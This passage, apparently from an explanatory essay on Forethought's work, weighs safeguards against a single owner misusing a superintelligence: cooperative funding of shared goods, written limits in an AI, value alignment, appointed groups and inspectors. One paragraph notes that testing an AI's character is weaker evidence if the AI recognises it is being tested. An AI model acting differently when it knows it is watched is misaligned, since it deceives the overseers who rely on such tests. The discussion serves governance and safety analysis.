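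All this depends on whether people give a larger share of their income when giving achieves more. Forethought acknowledges that people today rarely do so when they learn that charities are more effective. If they always give the same share, an agreement changes nothing. And if people completely stop wanting more for themselves at some level, as the optimistic argument assumes, a dictator may fund more of the shared good than 10 billion people would, because only one person's wants have to be met first.

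People might also agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, or on something that benefits only their own side. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a good for the nation 100 times as much as a good for all humanity. The nationalist does better by cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists than with all 10 billion people, because the larger group is only ten times as big.

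Forethought describes one way even a lone dictator might take part, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The dictator would have to believe that the universe contains very many distant minds that make decisions in a similar way. Choosing the shared good would then be evidence that those minds were choosing it too, so the dictator would expect far more of it to exist. This argument might persuade someone who accepts an unusual theory of rational choice, but few rulers have shown much interest in such theories.

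### How much each measure depends on the owner's character

Anyone who gives one person an obedient AI has to predict what that person will want, perhaps for centuries. Writing limits into an AI is easier, because it only requires predicting which orders would be harmful. For example, a rule against taking hostages would have applied whether Leopold wanted rubber or something else.

Value alignment makes the outcome depend on the AI's character rather than the owner's. That is an improvement in one way, because developers can test copies of the same AI in thousands of imaginary situations, including some in which it seems to hold great power. They can't do that with a person. The tests are weaker evidence, however, if the AI recognises that it is being tested.

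For a group, it matters who appointed the members and who can dismiss them, which is easier to find out than what someone will want in thirty years. Outside checks depend on the character of the inspectors as well as the owner, but a legislature can replace an inspector. Agreements to fund shared goods require enough people who value the same good thing, but those people don't have to be unusually generous.

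Groups, inspectors and agreements can limit an owner only if someone else has power, so people would have to set them up before anyone gained sole control of a superintelligence. After that, an owner who could retrain the AI could also remove its written limits, so whether those limits survived would depend on the owner's character.
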